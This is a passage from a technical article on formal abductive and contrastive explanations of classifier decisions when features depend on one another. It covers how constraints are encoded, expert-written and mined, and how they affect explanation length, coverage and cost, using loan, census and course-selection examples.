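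*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking them closely. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two prediction tasks and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

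People do not always prefer short explanations. Fürnkranz (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements from crowd workers and found no strong preference for simple rules. In some domains, people slightly preferred the longer ones. If people find additional conditions convincing, asking them which list they like better would be a poor test of a filter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on beliefs and goals, says that people may prefer less effective explanations.

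### Reasons to show several explanations

A list that is too short can mislead Ben as badly as one with superfluous entries. Suppose the bank also refuses anyone who earns less than $20,000, and Ben earns $18,000. Now {missed a payment} and {income below $20,000} are both sufficient explanations, and neither implies the other. If the bank mentions only the missed payment, Ben may get his record corrected, apply again and be refused again. A decision can be overturned only if none of its sufficient explanations still holds, so someone who wants to contest it needs to know all the independent ones.

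Under this argument, the bank does not have to keep {defaulted} on the list, because any possible change that makes "missed a payment" false also makes "defaulted" false. In general, if a specific explanation implies a more general one, any change that makes the general one false also makes the specific one false. Removing the specific explanation therefore hides no obstacle from the applicant, provided the dependency holds.

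An auditor checking for bias, however, could easily miss an explanation that mentions a protected characteristic if shown only one other. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, build a formula called the complete reason, from which one can derive all the abductive and contrastive explanations of a decision, and they list detecting bias among its uses. Darwiche and Hirth likewise note that these explanations can reveal things about a classifier well beyond the decision at hand.

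Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is not working, and its records count everyone on maternity leave as not working. A woman on leave has the AXpcs {not working} and {on maternity leave}. As with "female or pregnant", the list would be the same if the classifier also had a separate rule against maternity leave. The full list could lead an auditor to accuse the lender of using a feature its classifier ignores. A filtered list would contain only {not working}, and the auditor might never ask about maternity leave. The feature test described earlier would show whether the classifier uses that feature.

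Some human evidence also favours fuller explanations. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommender system by Kulesza and colleagues, who found that completeness helped people accurately understand how the system worked. They also cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely too much on the system. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

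People also would not always choose the most general explanation. According to Kliegr and colleagues, Tim Miller's survey of research on explanation in the social sciences examines how people select explanations, including the roles of causality, abnormality and comparison with what might have happened instead. If people favour abnormal causes, Ben may find "you defaulted" more informative than "you missed a payment", since many more people miss a payment than default. A filter that keeps only the most general explanation would remove the one he prefers, even though it would point him to the right record.

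One compromise is to group explanations instead of deleting them. Kliegr and colleagues suggest first showing a summary of each cluster of overlapping rules, which the reader can expand. They also recommend telling readers how much the rules overlap in the cases they cover. The economic experiments give this advice some support, since Enke and Zimmermann found that drawing people's attention to the overlap had a large effect on their estimates. For Ben, the bank could show {missed a payment} and list the default underneath it as a special case.

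## Finding the dependencies and checking them

Listing Ben's default under his missed payment is correct only if everyone who defaulted also missed a payment. An explainer cannot derive this from the classifier, so someone has to supply it as a constraint. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* names three sources of constraints: the encoding of the features, users' knowledge, and data mining. It makes sense to try them in that order, because encoding rules take little effort to write and are nearly always true, while mined rules are the most numerous and the least reliable.

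A missing constraint does less damage than a false one. Without a true constraint, abductive explanations may be longer than necessary and contrastive ones may describe impossible changes, but the abductive guarantee still holds. A false constraint makes the explainer ignore inputs that do occur, and an abductive explanation can fail on those inputs. Leaving out a doubtful constraint is therefore safer for anyone who needs the guarantee.

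### Rules that follow from the encoding

Encoding rules can be written from the type of each feature, without knowledge of the subject. For k thresholds on one number, it is enough to link each pair of neighbouring thresholds, which takes k − 1 rules such as "age over 40 implies age over 30". For a category with k one-hot columns, one rule per pair of columns prevents both from equalling 1, and a final rule requires at least one column to equal 1. A category with 14 values needs 91 pair rules plus the final one.

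The final rule is sometimes false, as *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* shows by contrasting traffic lights with shirts. If the data contain red, yellow and green lights, it is reasonable to assume that no other colour exists, so a light that is neither red nor yellow must be green. But a dataset of red, yellow and green shirts doesn't rule out a purple one, so only the pair rules are safe for shirts.

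PyXAI, a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, generates encoding rules from the feature types. According to its *Theories* page, the user labels features as numerical, categorical or binary, and marks the one-hot columns that belong together, using a pattern such as "A4*". In one example, encoding turns the 14 features of a credit-card dataset into 38 columns, and a forest of 100 trees uses 1,378 conditions on them. Writing the rules for that many conditions by hand would be tedious. In the example, unlisted features default to numerical, so a user who forgets to list a group of one-hot columns gets no rule that makes them mutually exclusive.

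A smaller example on the same page shows what the rules change. A bank grants a loan to anyone who earns at least $30,000, and to anyone who earns at least $20,000 and has repaid a previous loan. An applicant who earns $18,000 and has never repaid a loan is refused, and she asks for the shortest contrastive explanations. Without the encoding rules, PyXAI returns only one, an impossible change that makes "income ≥ $30,000" true and leaves "income ≥ $20,000" false. With the rules, it returns two. She could earn at least $30,000, or earn at least $20,000 and repay a loan. The impossible change had hidden the second option because it altered only one condition, and the function returns only the shortest explanations.

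PyXAI applies these rules only if the user declares the feature types, and omitting the rules can look like a bug. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported many incorrect explanations from the library. In their reply, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's developers acknowledged and fixed one error, which concerned tied votes in random forests, and attributed most of the other discrepancies to different definitions of an explanation. They also found that two of the incorrect contrastive explanations disappear when the user switches on the encoding rules.

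### Rules from experts

Other constraints depend on facts about the world. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each kind. "Age ≥ 21 implies age ≥ 18" follows from arithmetic, but "a person is of age exactly when age ≥ 18" has to come from someone who knows the local law.

Expert rules can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives the example rule that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. Whether this is true depends on how the dataset defines the two features. If "salary" means earnings over the past year and "unemployed" means out of work today, someone who lost a well-paid job last month breaks the rule.

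Experts can also miss constraints, as Siala and colleagues note. One way to find the missing constraints is to show an expert the solver's counterexamples and ask whether such inputs could exist. An expert can more easily reject "a husband who is not married" on sight than think of the rule in advance.

Some recent systems use a language model in place of a human expert. These systems generate artificial data, but they need the same kind of rules as explanations do. *Mixed-Type Relational Database Synthesis with Graph-Prompted Language Model* (2026) reports that simply asking a model to list all the dependencies in a database can give an incomplete and inaccurate set. Its system therefore gives the model summaries of the data and example records, then tests the proposed rules over several rounds, allowing a small share of violations for each rule. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data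 Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026), the model can propose that some columns determine another, and the surrounding program then fills in the value that most records show. Both methods tolerate exceptions, which may be sensible for generating realistic data, but an abductive explanation that relies on such a rule loses its guarantee for the exceptions.

### Mining rules from data

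Yu and colleagues extract rules automatically from the training data. Their method has five steps:

1. Drop the class column. A rule that predicts the class describes the labels, not which inputs are possible.
2. Choose one feature value, such as "status = married", and treat it as if it were the class to predict.
3. Use a MaxSAT solver to find a rule that predicts this value. Such a solver satisfies every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as it can. Here the hard constraints exclude any rule that a training record contradicts, and the soft ones favour short rules. Each resulting rule is minimal, meaning that it would no longer fit the data if any of its conditions were removed.
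4. Add the rule to the solver as a clause, so that the solver does not return an equivalent version of it when it turns to another feature.
5. Repeat for the other values and features, until no rules are left or the search reaches a limit on time, number of rules or rule size.

Six census records from the paper show what the method can find.

| Marital status | Relationship | Sex | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
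| married | husband | male | sales |
| married | wife | female | sales |
| married | wife | female | professional |
| married | wife | female | professional |
| separated | not in family | male | service |
| never married | unmarried | male | blue-collar |

With "married" as the target, Yu and colleagues obtain "if husband, then married" and "if wife, then married". But "if female, then married" and "if sales, then married" fit these records equally well. The method cannot distinguish a fact about marriage from a coincidence in six records, so it needs extensive and trustworthy data.

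In experiments published in 2023, Yu and colleagues used 24 public datasets. They divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 datasets in total. With rules limited to size 5, the method found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset, compared with 2,116 without a limit. It finished within 30 seconds on 59 of the 62 datasets and within 3,000 seconds on the other three.

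The limit excludes few useful rules on most datasets. For three of the four datasets the researchers examined in detail, fewer than 11% of the rules that helped shorten explanations were larger than size 5. For the fourth, which covers recidivism, the share was 26% to 29%, depending on the model.

"Superfluous and Redundant Explanations of Classifiers with Dependent Features" also compares its method with Eclat, an established algorithm for mining if-then patterns, set to return only rules without exceptions. Eclat finished on 58 of the 62 datasets, and the new method was as fast or faster on the vast majority. Eclat returned more rules, partly because it cannot express "not". If a feature has the values 0, 1 and 2, Eclat needs separate rules for 1 and 2, while the new method needs only one rule for "not 0".

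On held-out data, the rules had an average accuracy above 99%. But a rule can have high accuracy and still often fail when it applies, because Yu and colleagues measured accuracy over all test records, and a record to which a rule does not apply cannot violate it. For example, a rule that applies to 2% of records and fails for half of them would still have 99% accuracy. Rare failures also add up across many rules. If each of 1,964 rules fails on about 0.9% of records, a new record violates about 18 rules on average, although the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual records.

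### Which rules an explanation relied on

Nobody can review 2,000 rules for every decision, but an explanation usually depends on only some of them. Yu and colleagues find these with a version of the deletion procedure that removes rules instead of literals. It first checks whether the explanation guarantees the decision without any rules. If so, the explanation depends on none. Otherwise, it removes each rule in turn and restores it if the decision is no longer guaranteed. Each remaining rule is necessary, given the others.

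In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship status is "not in family". When all inputs are considered, the only AXp contains his marital status, relationship status and sex. The rule "if male and not in family, then separated" removes marital status from the explanation, and the procedure would report this rule to the reader.

A reader could reasonably reject the rule, because a man who lives outside a family may also be divorced or never have married. However, the classifier only checks whether he is married. The weaker rule "if male and not in family, then not married" is more plausible and supports the same explanation. So it is worth checking whether a weaker rule would be enough before rejecting an explanation because of a doubtful one.

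The procedure returns one set of rules that supports the explanation, but other sets may support it too. If a reader rejects a rule, the software should therefore delete that rule and test the explanation again. If the explanation no longer guarantees the decision, the software has to compute a new explanation.

### Using mined rules to change the model

In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) first train a decision tree or a random forest and describe each training record by the conditions in that model. They then mine association rules that have at least one supporting record and no exceptions in the training data. They start with the best-supported rules and skip any that conflict with an earlier one.

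The paper edits the model using up to 100 rules that predict the class, so that every input a rule covers receives the class that rule predicts. It adds the other 100 to 100,000 rules to the encoding rules as constraints for computing explanations.

The researchers tested this on 13 datasets, each split ten times into 70% training and 30% test data. The edits raised the F-score, which combines precision and recall, on 12 of the 13 datasets for forests and 12 for single trees. Most gains were small. The models often grew, and one tree went from 189 nodes to about 97,600. The table shows results for random forests on five of the datasets.

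| Dataset | Records | F-score before and after | Explanations shorter by, with up to 100 rules | With up to 100,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cnae | 1,080 | 0.86, 0.94 | 16.8% | 96.7% |
| divorce | 170 | 0.95, 0.96 | 9.5% | 82.6% |
| biodegradation | 1,055 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.1% | 37.4% |
| compas | 6,172 | 0.57, 0.58 | 0% | 7.4% |
| balance | 576 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

The gains in prediction were measured on held-out data, so they are good evidence that the rules about the class are useful. The reduction in explanation length is harder to interpret, because Audemard and colleagues first discarded every test input that violated a mined rule, and those are the inputs on which a shortened explanation could fail.

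Some of the shortening may also come from rules that hold in the data only by chance. With the largest rule sets, forest explanations shrank by about 30% or more on all four datasets with fewer than 200 records, but by more than 20% on only two of the other nine. Small datasets contain fewer counterexamples to false rules, which could explain this pattern, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Audemard and colleagues recommend that users keep only the rules they trust, but no user could read 100,000 rules.

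### How a false rule breaks an explanation

Suppose a lender's classifier grants a loan to anyone who owns a home and is employed. The training data contain 100 people.

| Owns a home | Employed | Training records | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | grant |
| no | yes | 35 | refuse |
| no | no | 25 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0 | refuse |

Dana owns a home and has a job, so the lender grants her a loan. Her only AXp over all inputs is {owns a home, employed}. A miner finds the rule "if a person owns a home, they are employed", which holds for all 40 homeowners in the data. Under this rule, {owns a home} guarantees the decision, so the explainer drops "employed".

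Then Erik, a retired homeowner, applies. He fits Dana's explanation, but the lender refuses him because the classifier still requires a job. The shortened explanation guarantees approval only for homeowners who obey the rule.

The false rule also removes one of Dana's contrastive explanations. Over all inputs she has two, {owns a home} and {employed}, because she would be denied the loan if either changed. The rule excludes unemployed homeowners, so {employed} no longer counts as an explanation. If Dana plans to retire before applying for another loan, {employed} is the explanation she most needs.

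The attribution procedure would list the rule alongside Dana's explanation. A loan officer who has met retired homeowners could reject the rule, and the explainer would then return {owns a home, employed}.

### What to check

**Violations in held-out data.** Yu and colleagues suggest testing mined rules on validation or test data and removing those that are not accurate enough. The test should count only the records to which a rule applies, for the reason given above. It can still miss exceptions when few such records exist. If 5% of homeowners are retired and the held-out data contain ten homeowners, there is a 60% chance that none of them is retired.

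The software should also check each new input against the rules before explaining it. If an input violates a rule, either the rule or the record is wrong. An explanation computed anyway may be meaningless, because if no possible input matches its literals, it trivially guarantees every decision.

A rule's **support** is the number of records that satisfy both its "if" part and its "then" part. Some researchers, including Audemard and colleagues, express it as a share of all records. The table gives the highest exception rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no exceptions, assuming the records are a random sample.

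| Supporting records, with no exceptions | Exception rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.7% |
| 4,000 | 0.07% |

These figures assume the rule was chosen before looking at the data. A miner tries many candidates and keeps the ones that fit, so coincidences are more likely. If it tried 10,000 false rules, each applying to 40 records and having a 10% exception rate, about 150 would show no exceptions. *Auto-Relate* (2026), which concerns relationships between table columns, uses statistical tests to remove candidates that hold only by coincidence or because the table covers too few values.

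Allowing no exceptions also has a drawback, because a single recording error can eliminate a true rule. A Census Bureau paper describes earlier research in which a small share of people in opposite-sex couples had misreported their sex. One husband recorded as female is enough to eliminate "if husband, then male". An expert can restore such a rule after looking at the exceptions.

**Biased samples.** If the whole dataset excludes an exception, the held-out data will not contain it either. According to UCI's *Adult* page, the 48,842 records behind Yu and colleagues' example come from the 1994 census database and include only people over 16 who worked more than zero hours a week. A sample selected this way would contain no fully retired homeowners like Erik, however large it was, so the false rule about homeowners would have thousands of supporting records and pass every held-out test.

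The way an organisation codes its data can have the same effect. According to an older Census Bureau note on unmarried couples, the bureau counted only opposite-sex couples as married-couple households. Mining those household records would produce a rule, with no exceptions, that married partners have different sexes. That rule describes the bureau's categories at the time and would fail on data that record same-sex marriages. Catching such rules requires finding out who was left out of the data and how the categories were defined, then comparing the rules with records from another source or a later year.

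## Computing explanations over possible inputs only

Once someone has collected the constraints and checked them, the explainer can ignore every input that breaks them. Let C(y) mean "y satisfies all the constraints". A set of literals E, taken from a possible input x, guarantees κ(x) over the possible inputs when

∀y ∈ 𝔽: C(y) ∧ E(y) → κ(y) = κ(x)

and it is a constrained explanation (AXpc) when no proper subset of E meets the same condition. The only difference from the definition of an AXp is the condition C(y), which prevents an impossible input from serving as a counterexample.

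### Reducing the problem to ordinary explanations

Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as a function that has no defined output on impossible inputs. The idea comes from circuit design, where engineers since the 1950s have marked impossible input combinations as "don't care" and given them whichever output makes the circuit simplest. For an explanation, the best choice is to give every impossible input the decision being explained, so that none of these inputs can be a counterexample.

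For a positive decision, this gives the function "constraints imply decision", which outputs 1 on every impossible input and agrees with the classifier on every possible one. Its AXps are exactly the classifier's AXpcs, because "the constraints and the explanation together imply the decision" is equivalent to "the explanation implies that the constraints imply the decision". Software that computes AXps can therefore compute AXpcs if given this function. Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) arrived at the same reduction at about the same time in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, writing the function as "decision or not constraints".

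Using "constraints and decision" to explain a positive decision is a mistake, because it outputs 0 on every impossible input. Every impossible input then becomes a counterexample, so an explanation has to guarantee both that the input is possible and that the classifier accepts it.

For a negative decision, impossible inputs should count as 0 instead, so "constraints and decision" is the right function for explaining why the classifier output 0. A practitioner who uses one combined function for both approvals and refusals will get the explanations for one of them wrong.

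### The job-interview example

The earlier example shows the effect of each choice. Its classifier shortlists graduates by their courses in Logic (L), Knowledge Representation (K), Probability (P) and Artificial Intelligence (A). The school requires P or L, A requires P, and K requires A or L. These rules leave nine possible combinations of courses, and the classifier shortlists five of them.

| Courses taken | AXps of "constraints and decision" | AXps over all inputs | AXpcs |
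|---|---|---|---|
| P, A | {no L, P, A} | {no L, P, A} | {no L, A} |
| K, P, A | {no L, P, A}, {K, P, A} | {no L, P, A}, {K, P} | {no L, A}, {K} |
| L, K | {L, K, no A} | {L, K} | {K} |
| L, K, P | {L, K, no A}, {L, K, P} | {L, K}, {K, P} | {K} |
| L, K, P, A | {L, K, P}, {K, P, A} | {L, K}, {K, P} | {K} |

For the student in the first row, the deletion procedure can now drop Probability, because the only counterexamples were impossible students. It keeps "no Logic" because the classifier rejects students who took Logic, Probability and Artificial Intelligence, which is a possible combination. It keeps Artificial Intelligence because the classifier also rejects students who took only Probability.

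When only possible inputs are considered, having taken Knowledge Representation is sufficient for acceptance. It isn't sufficient over all inputs, because the classifier would reject a student who took only that course, which the school's rules don't allow.

Some explanations in the "constraints and decision" column are misleading. For the student who took Logic and Knowledge Representation, the explanation includes not taking Artificial Intelligence as part of the reason for being shortlisted, although the classifier does not count that course against students. It is included because a student who took all three courses would lack the prerequisite for Artificial Intelligence, and the combined function classifies that impossible case as a rejection.

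The problem gets worse as the number of constraints grows. In the head-injury study, one-hot encoding turned five features into 25 columns. For the patient described earlier, using "constraints and decision" gave a single explanation that fixed all 25 columns, because all of them must be fixed to guarantee that exactly one column per feature equals 1. By comparison, the AXp over all inputs has four literals, and the shortest AXpc has three.

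### Every AXp contains an AXpc

The AXpcs in the table are never longer than the AXps they replace. This holds in general because every AXp contains an AXpc. An AXp E guarantees the decision over all inputs, so it also guarantees it over the possible ones. If the deletion procedure starts from E and accepts only possible inputs as counterexamples, it stops at an AXpc, a subset of E that still guarantees the decision over the possible inputs and from which no literal can be removed without losing that guarantee.

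So the shortest AXpc is never longer than the shortest AXp. By the same argument, every explanation from "constraints and decision" contains an AXp, because that function has at least as many counterexamples as the classifier.

Removing unnecessary literals can also change the result of an audit. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes a classifier that awards a bonus to employees who met their goals and are either female or not pregnant. For a pregnant woman who met her goals, the only AXp over all inputs is {female, met her goals}, so the decision appears to depend on sex. The literal "female" appears only because the classifier would deny the bonus to a pregnant man. The only explanation over the possible inputs is {met her goals}, because every employee who met their goals gets the bonus.

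### The list can grow

The number of explanations has no such guarantee. In the job-interview example, it falls for two of the five students and stays the same for the others. Gorji and Rubin found that it rose in both of their studies on trained decision trees.

| Decision | AXps over all inputs | AXpcs with the encoding constraint | AXpcs with the rules of play added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-injury patient | 1 | 8 (2 distinct) | not applicable |
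| Tic-tac-toe board | 8 | 11 | 46 |

The patient's eight explanations are logically different, but only two are distinct under the constraints. The repetition probably comes from the encoding, since "motor category 5" means the same as "none of the other five motor categories", and "pupil category 1" means the same as "neither of the other two". With two ways to state each of these facts and the two age conditions reported earlier, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 explanations. The equivalence check described earlier removes this kind of repetition.

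That check would not shorten the tic-tac-toe list under the rules of play, because no two of its 46 explanations are equivalent. Each applies to a different set of boards. A reader who wanted to know why the tree recognised three Xs in a row would have to read almost six times as many explanations as with no constraints.

The shortest explanations became shorter over the whole head-injury model. Gorji and Rubin compared the lengths on the 5,440 inputs, out of 109,120, that had no explanation of one or two literals.

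| Length of the shortest explanation | Over all inputs | Over the possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 literals | 27% | 56% |
| 4 literals | 29% | 37% |
| 5 literals | 44% | 7% |

These inputs are about 5% of the total. The others already had very short explanations, so the constraints had little left to remove.

### Results on larger models

Gorji and Rubin compiled each classifier and its constraints into a decision diagram, a graph from which software can read all the explanations. These diagrams can become very large as the number of features grows. Yu and colleagues avoid them by adding the constraints to the formula that the solver already uses for the model. When the deletion procedure searches for a counterexample, the solver can then return only an input that satisfies the constraints. This works for any classifier that can be encoded as a formula, including those with more than two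 classes.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues published experiments on decision lists (if-then rules applied in order), boosted trees, and binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values. They used the mined rules from the previous section as constraints. The table shows how the average length of the shortest explanation changed on four datasets.

| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
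|---|---|---|---|
| adult (census) | 7.46 to 3.65 | 5.02 to 2.84 | 7.51 to 3.00 |
| compas | 5.65 to 3.74 | 3.91 to 3.09 | 4.40 to 2.79 |
| lending | 5.30 to 4.30 | 1.99 to 1.80 | 4.36 to 2.49 |
| recidivism | 9.51 to 5.58 | 6.04 to 4.04 | 7.01 to 4.01 |

The reductions range from about 10% to 60%. In one case, a network's shortest explanation went from 17 features to 2. The models were small even for their time. The boosted trees had 25 trees of depth three per class, and the widest network layer had 64 units, so the figures are weak evidence about much larger models. Some of the shortening may also depend on mined rules that are false.

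With the extra constraints, the average time to find an abductive explanation fell from 2 to 1 milliseconds for decision lists and from 196 to 152 for networks, and rose from 80 to 82 for boosted trees. The constraints lengthen the formula, but they also rule out many inputs that the solver would otherwise have to consider.

### Contrastive explanations get longer

A contrastive explanation (CXp) under constraints is a minimal set of features that can be changed to flip the decision and still give a possible input. When features depend on one another, several may have to change together, so constraints tend to make these explanations longer. On the census data, the average length of the shortest CXp rose from 1.00 to 1.60 features for decision lists, from 1.10 to 2.13 for boosted trees and from 1.40 to 2.15 for networks. In an extreme case with boosted trees, it rose from 1 to 15.

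The earlier example of the separated man who is "not in family" shows why. The classifier predicts a high income for anyone married, a low income for any other man who is not a husband, and a high income for everyone else. Suppose the constraints are "if male and not in family, then separated" and "if husband, then married".

| | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Over all inputs | {status, relationship, sex} | {status}, {relationship}, {sex} |
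| Over the possible inputs | {status, sex}, {relationship, sex} | {sex}, {status, relationship} |

Over all inputs, changing his marital status to "married" is enough to flip the prediction, but the first constraint forbids this while he remains a man who is "not in family". Changing his relationship to "husband" is also enough over all inputs, but the second constraint forbids it while he remains separated. He therefore has to change both. This longer explanation is more useful because it describes a change that could happen.

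The proof that constraints never shorten contrastive explanations is similar to the earlier one. A change that flips the decision and leads to a possible input also flips it when all inputs are allowed, so every constrained CXp contains an unconstrained one. But an unconstrained CXp may not be contained in any constrained one. Suppose a classifier outputs whether the sum of three yes/no features is odd or even, and the first two features are always equal. When all inputs are allowed, changing the first feature alone flips the output. When only possible inputs are allowed, the first two features must change together, which doesn't affect whether the sum is odd or even. Only a change to the third feature can flip the output, so the CXp {first feature} disappears and no larger CXp containing it takes its place. Yu and colleagues did not encounter such a case in their experiments.

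The table also illustrates a duality between the two kinds of explanation. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, the contrastive change could flip the decision while leaving intact every literal of the abductive explanation, and those literals are supposed to guarantee the decision. More precisely, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every abductive explanation, and the reverse also holds. Yu and colleagues prove that this duality still holds under constraints, provided that both kinds of explanation use the same ones, so algorithms that compute one kind of explanation from the other still work.

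The duality also helps check explanations. In their version of this example, Yu and colleagues use only the first constraint and give {status, relationship} as a contrastive explanation. With that constraint alone, the only abductive explanation is {relationship, sex}, so by duality the contrastive ones must be {relationship} and {sex}. {status, relationship} is therefore minimal only if the second constraint also applies.

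### Judging other explainers

Constraints matter for testing explanations as well as for computing them. The popular methods SHAP and LIME score each feature's influence on a decision, and Anchor returns an if-then rule. None of them proves that its output guarantees the decision. Yu and colleagues checked whether the features that each method presented as supporting the decision did guarantee it, first over all inputs and then over only those that the mined rules allow.

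| Share of explanations that were sufficient | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% to 31% | 38% to 61% | 8% to 48% |
| SHAP | 49% to 92% | 73% to 94% | 59% to 95% |
| Anchor | 24% to 74% | 14% to 73% | 7% to 70% |

The explanations were the same in both tests. Many failed the first test only because of counterexamples that the rules exclude. An evaluation that ignores dependencies can therefore make these methods look much worse than they are in practice.

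The second test can also be too easy to pass. Every added rule removes counterexamples, so a false rule can raise a method's score but never lower it. Long explanations also pass more easily than short ones. Yu and colleagues found that most of the sufficient explanations contained many unnecessary features, so a high score for SHAP does not mean its explanations were concise.

### How constraints affect the cost for decision trees

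Without constraints, decision trees are among the easiest models to explain. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that some forms of constraint make them harder to explain. In the table, "fast" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, "hard" means none exists unless P = NP, and "too many" means the list can be exponentially long.

| Task | No constraints | Clauses with two parts | Tractable constraints in general | Any constraints |
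|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AXp | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| One shortest AXp | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| All AXps | too many | too many | too many | too many |
| One CXp | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| One shortest CXp | fast | fast | hard | hard |
| All CXps | fast | fast | too many | too many |

With arbitrary constraints, finding a single AXp is hard even for a tree that tests only one feature. A set of literals guarantees the tree's output exactly when the literals and constraints together determine that feature's value. Checking this can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle written as a formula.

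This is consistent with the reduction, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with very little computation, because the ordinary problem can be solved quickly only if the combined function has a form that is easy to explain. A decision tree combined with arbitrary constraints is generally no longer a small decision tree, so the fast algorithms for trees do not apply to it.

Constraints are tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any given clause follows from them. The most convenient constraints are clauses with two literals, because all the results for unconstrained trees still hold under them. Examples include rules that link thresholds ("age over 40 implies age over 30") and rules that prevent two categories from holding at once.

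With more than two categories, the rule that at least one category must hold has more than two parts. It remains tractable, but it can greatly increase the number of contrastive explanations (CXps). Suppose a tree raises an alarm when at least one of ten traffic lights is red, and all ten are currently red. To stop the alarm, every light must turn yellow or green. Each colour has its own column, so each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of new colours is a separate CXp. If the constraints allowed a light to have no listed colour, the only CXp would be to switch off the ten "red" columns.

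Rules from experts or data mining often have three or more parts, such as "if married and male, then husband". With such rules, there may no longer be a guarantee that explanations can be computed quickly. One remedy is to compile the constraints in advance into a tractable form, but the result can be too large to use. These results concern the worst case. Yu and colleagues measured running times and found that a solver can handle about 2,000 mined rules on models of moderate size.

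Some impossible inputs can't be excluded by rules that anyone can write down. For example, no short list of constraints separates images of digits from random pixels. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) replace C(y) with a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or not. They prove that how hard it is to explain the classifier then depends mainly on this detector. If a decision tree distinguishes 0s from 1s, finding a sufficient explanation takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-hard when a neural network is added to detect realistic images. The explanation's guarantee is also only as reliable as the detector, because a real image that the detector rejects can't serve as a counterexample.

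### Why gratuitous explanations remain

Restricting the inputs can add superfluous explanations, as it did for the classifier "not f1" earlier. Cooper and Marques-Silva give the example of a medicine that doctors prescribe to everyone with flu except pregnant women. Bob has flu and is prescribed it. Over the possible inputs, the explanations for his prescription are {flu, not pregnant} and {flu, male}. The second is correct, but it could suggest to Bob that doctors prefer to give the medicine to men.

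An added explanation can even include a fact that counts against the decision. Yu and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of three features equal 1, like a committee of three that decides by majority. Suppose that whenever Carol votes no, the other two members vote yes. When a proposal passes despite Carol's vote, {Carol voted no} is an AXpc, because her no vote guarantees that the other two formed a majority.

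The reduction itself causes this. For the earlier classifier "not f1", with the constraint that f1 = 1 forces f2 = 1, the function "constraints imply decision" outputs 0 only on (1, 1), so it equals "f1 = 0 or f2 = 0". The two features play identical roles in this function, although the classifier uses only f1. Comparing explanations of the function by set inclusion therefore gives no basis for choosing {f1 = 0} over {f2 = 0}.

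The constraint itself does distinguish them, since {f1 = 0} applies to more possible inputs, and an explainer could discard {f2 = 0} for covering fewer. Cooper and Amgoud adopted such a requirement. Gorji and Rubin considered it but decided against it because it can also discard shorter explanations.

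## Filtering explanations by coverage

Comparing literals cannot rank the constrained explanations (AXpcs) {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 0}, so Cooper and Amgoud compare the possible inputs each one applies to.

### Coverage and subsumption

The coverage of an explanation E is the set of possible inputs to which it applies:

cov(E) = {y ∈ 𝔽 : C(y) ∧ E(y)}

As before, C(y) means that y satisfies all the constraints, and E(y) means that y agrees with every literal in E. In the "not f1" example, f1 = 1 forces f2 = 1, so the possible inputs are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The coverage of {f1 = 0} is {(0, 0), (0, 1)}, and the coverage of {f2 = 0} is {(0, 0)}.

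E1 subsumes E2 if the coverage of E1 contains the coverage of E2. It strictly subsumes E2 if it also covers a possible input that E2 does not. Subsumption is the earlier implication test in different terms, so a solver can compare two explanations without listing the inputs they cover. Listing them would often be impractical, because 30 yes/no features allow about a billion inputs.

Removing a literal from an explanation never reduces its coverage. If all inputs are possible, an explanation E1 of a decision can subsume another, E2, only if E1 is a subset of E2. Suppose E1 contains a literal that E2 lacks. Some input then satisfies every literal in E2 but has a different value for the extra feature, so E2 covers an input that E1 does not. Set inclusion is therefore the right comparison for independent features. When features depend on one another, the input that would separate E1 from E2 may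 be impossible, so {f1 = 0} can subsume {f2 = 0} although they have no literal in common.

Subsumption also depends on the constraints. Adding a constraint can only remove inputs, so if E1 subsumed E2 before, it still does, though perhaps no longer strictly. Removing a constraint can end the relation. For example, {female} subsumes {pregnant} only while a constraint rules out pregnant men. If an expert rejects a mined rule, the software has to compare the explanations again.

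The argument for preferring wider coverage is that it helps people predict decisions in situations other than their own, as *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* points out. Alice, who earns $45,000 and has repaid a loan, has only one abductive explanation if literals must state exact values: {income = $45,000}. It is correct, but she can't use it to predict whether she would still get a loan on $44,000. She can predict this from {income ≥ $40,000}, which strictly subsumes the first explanation.

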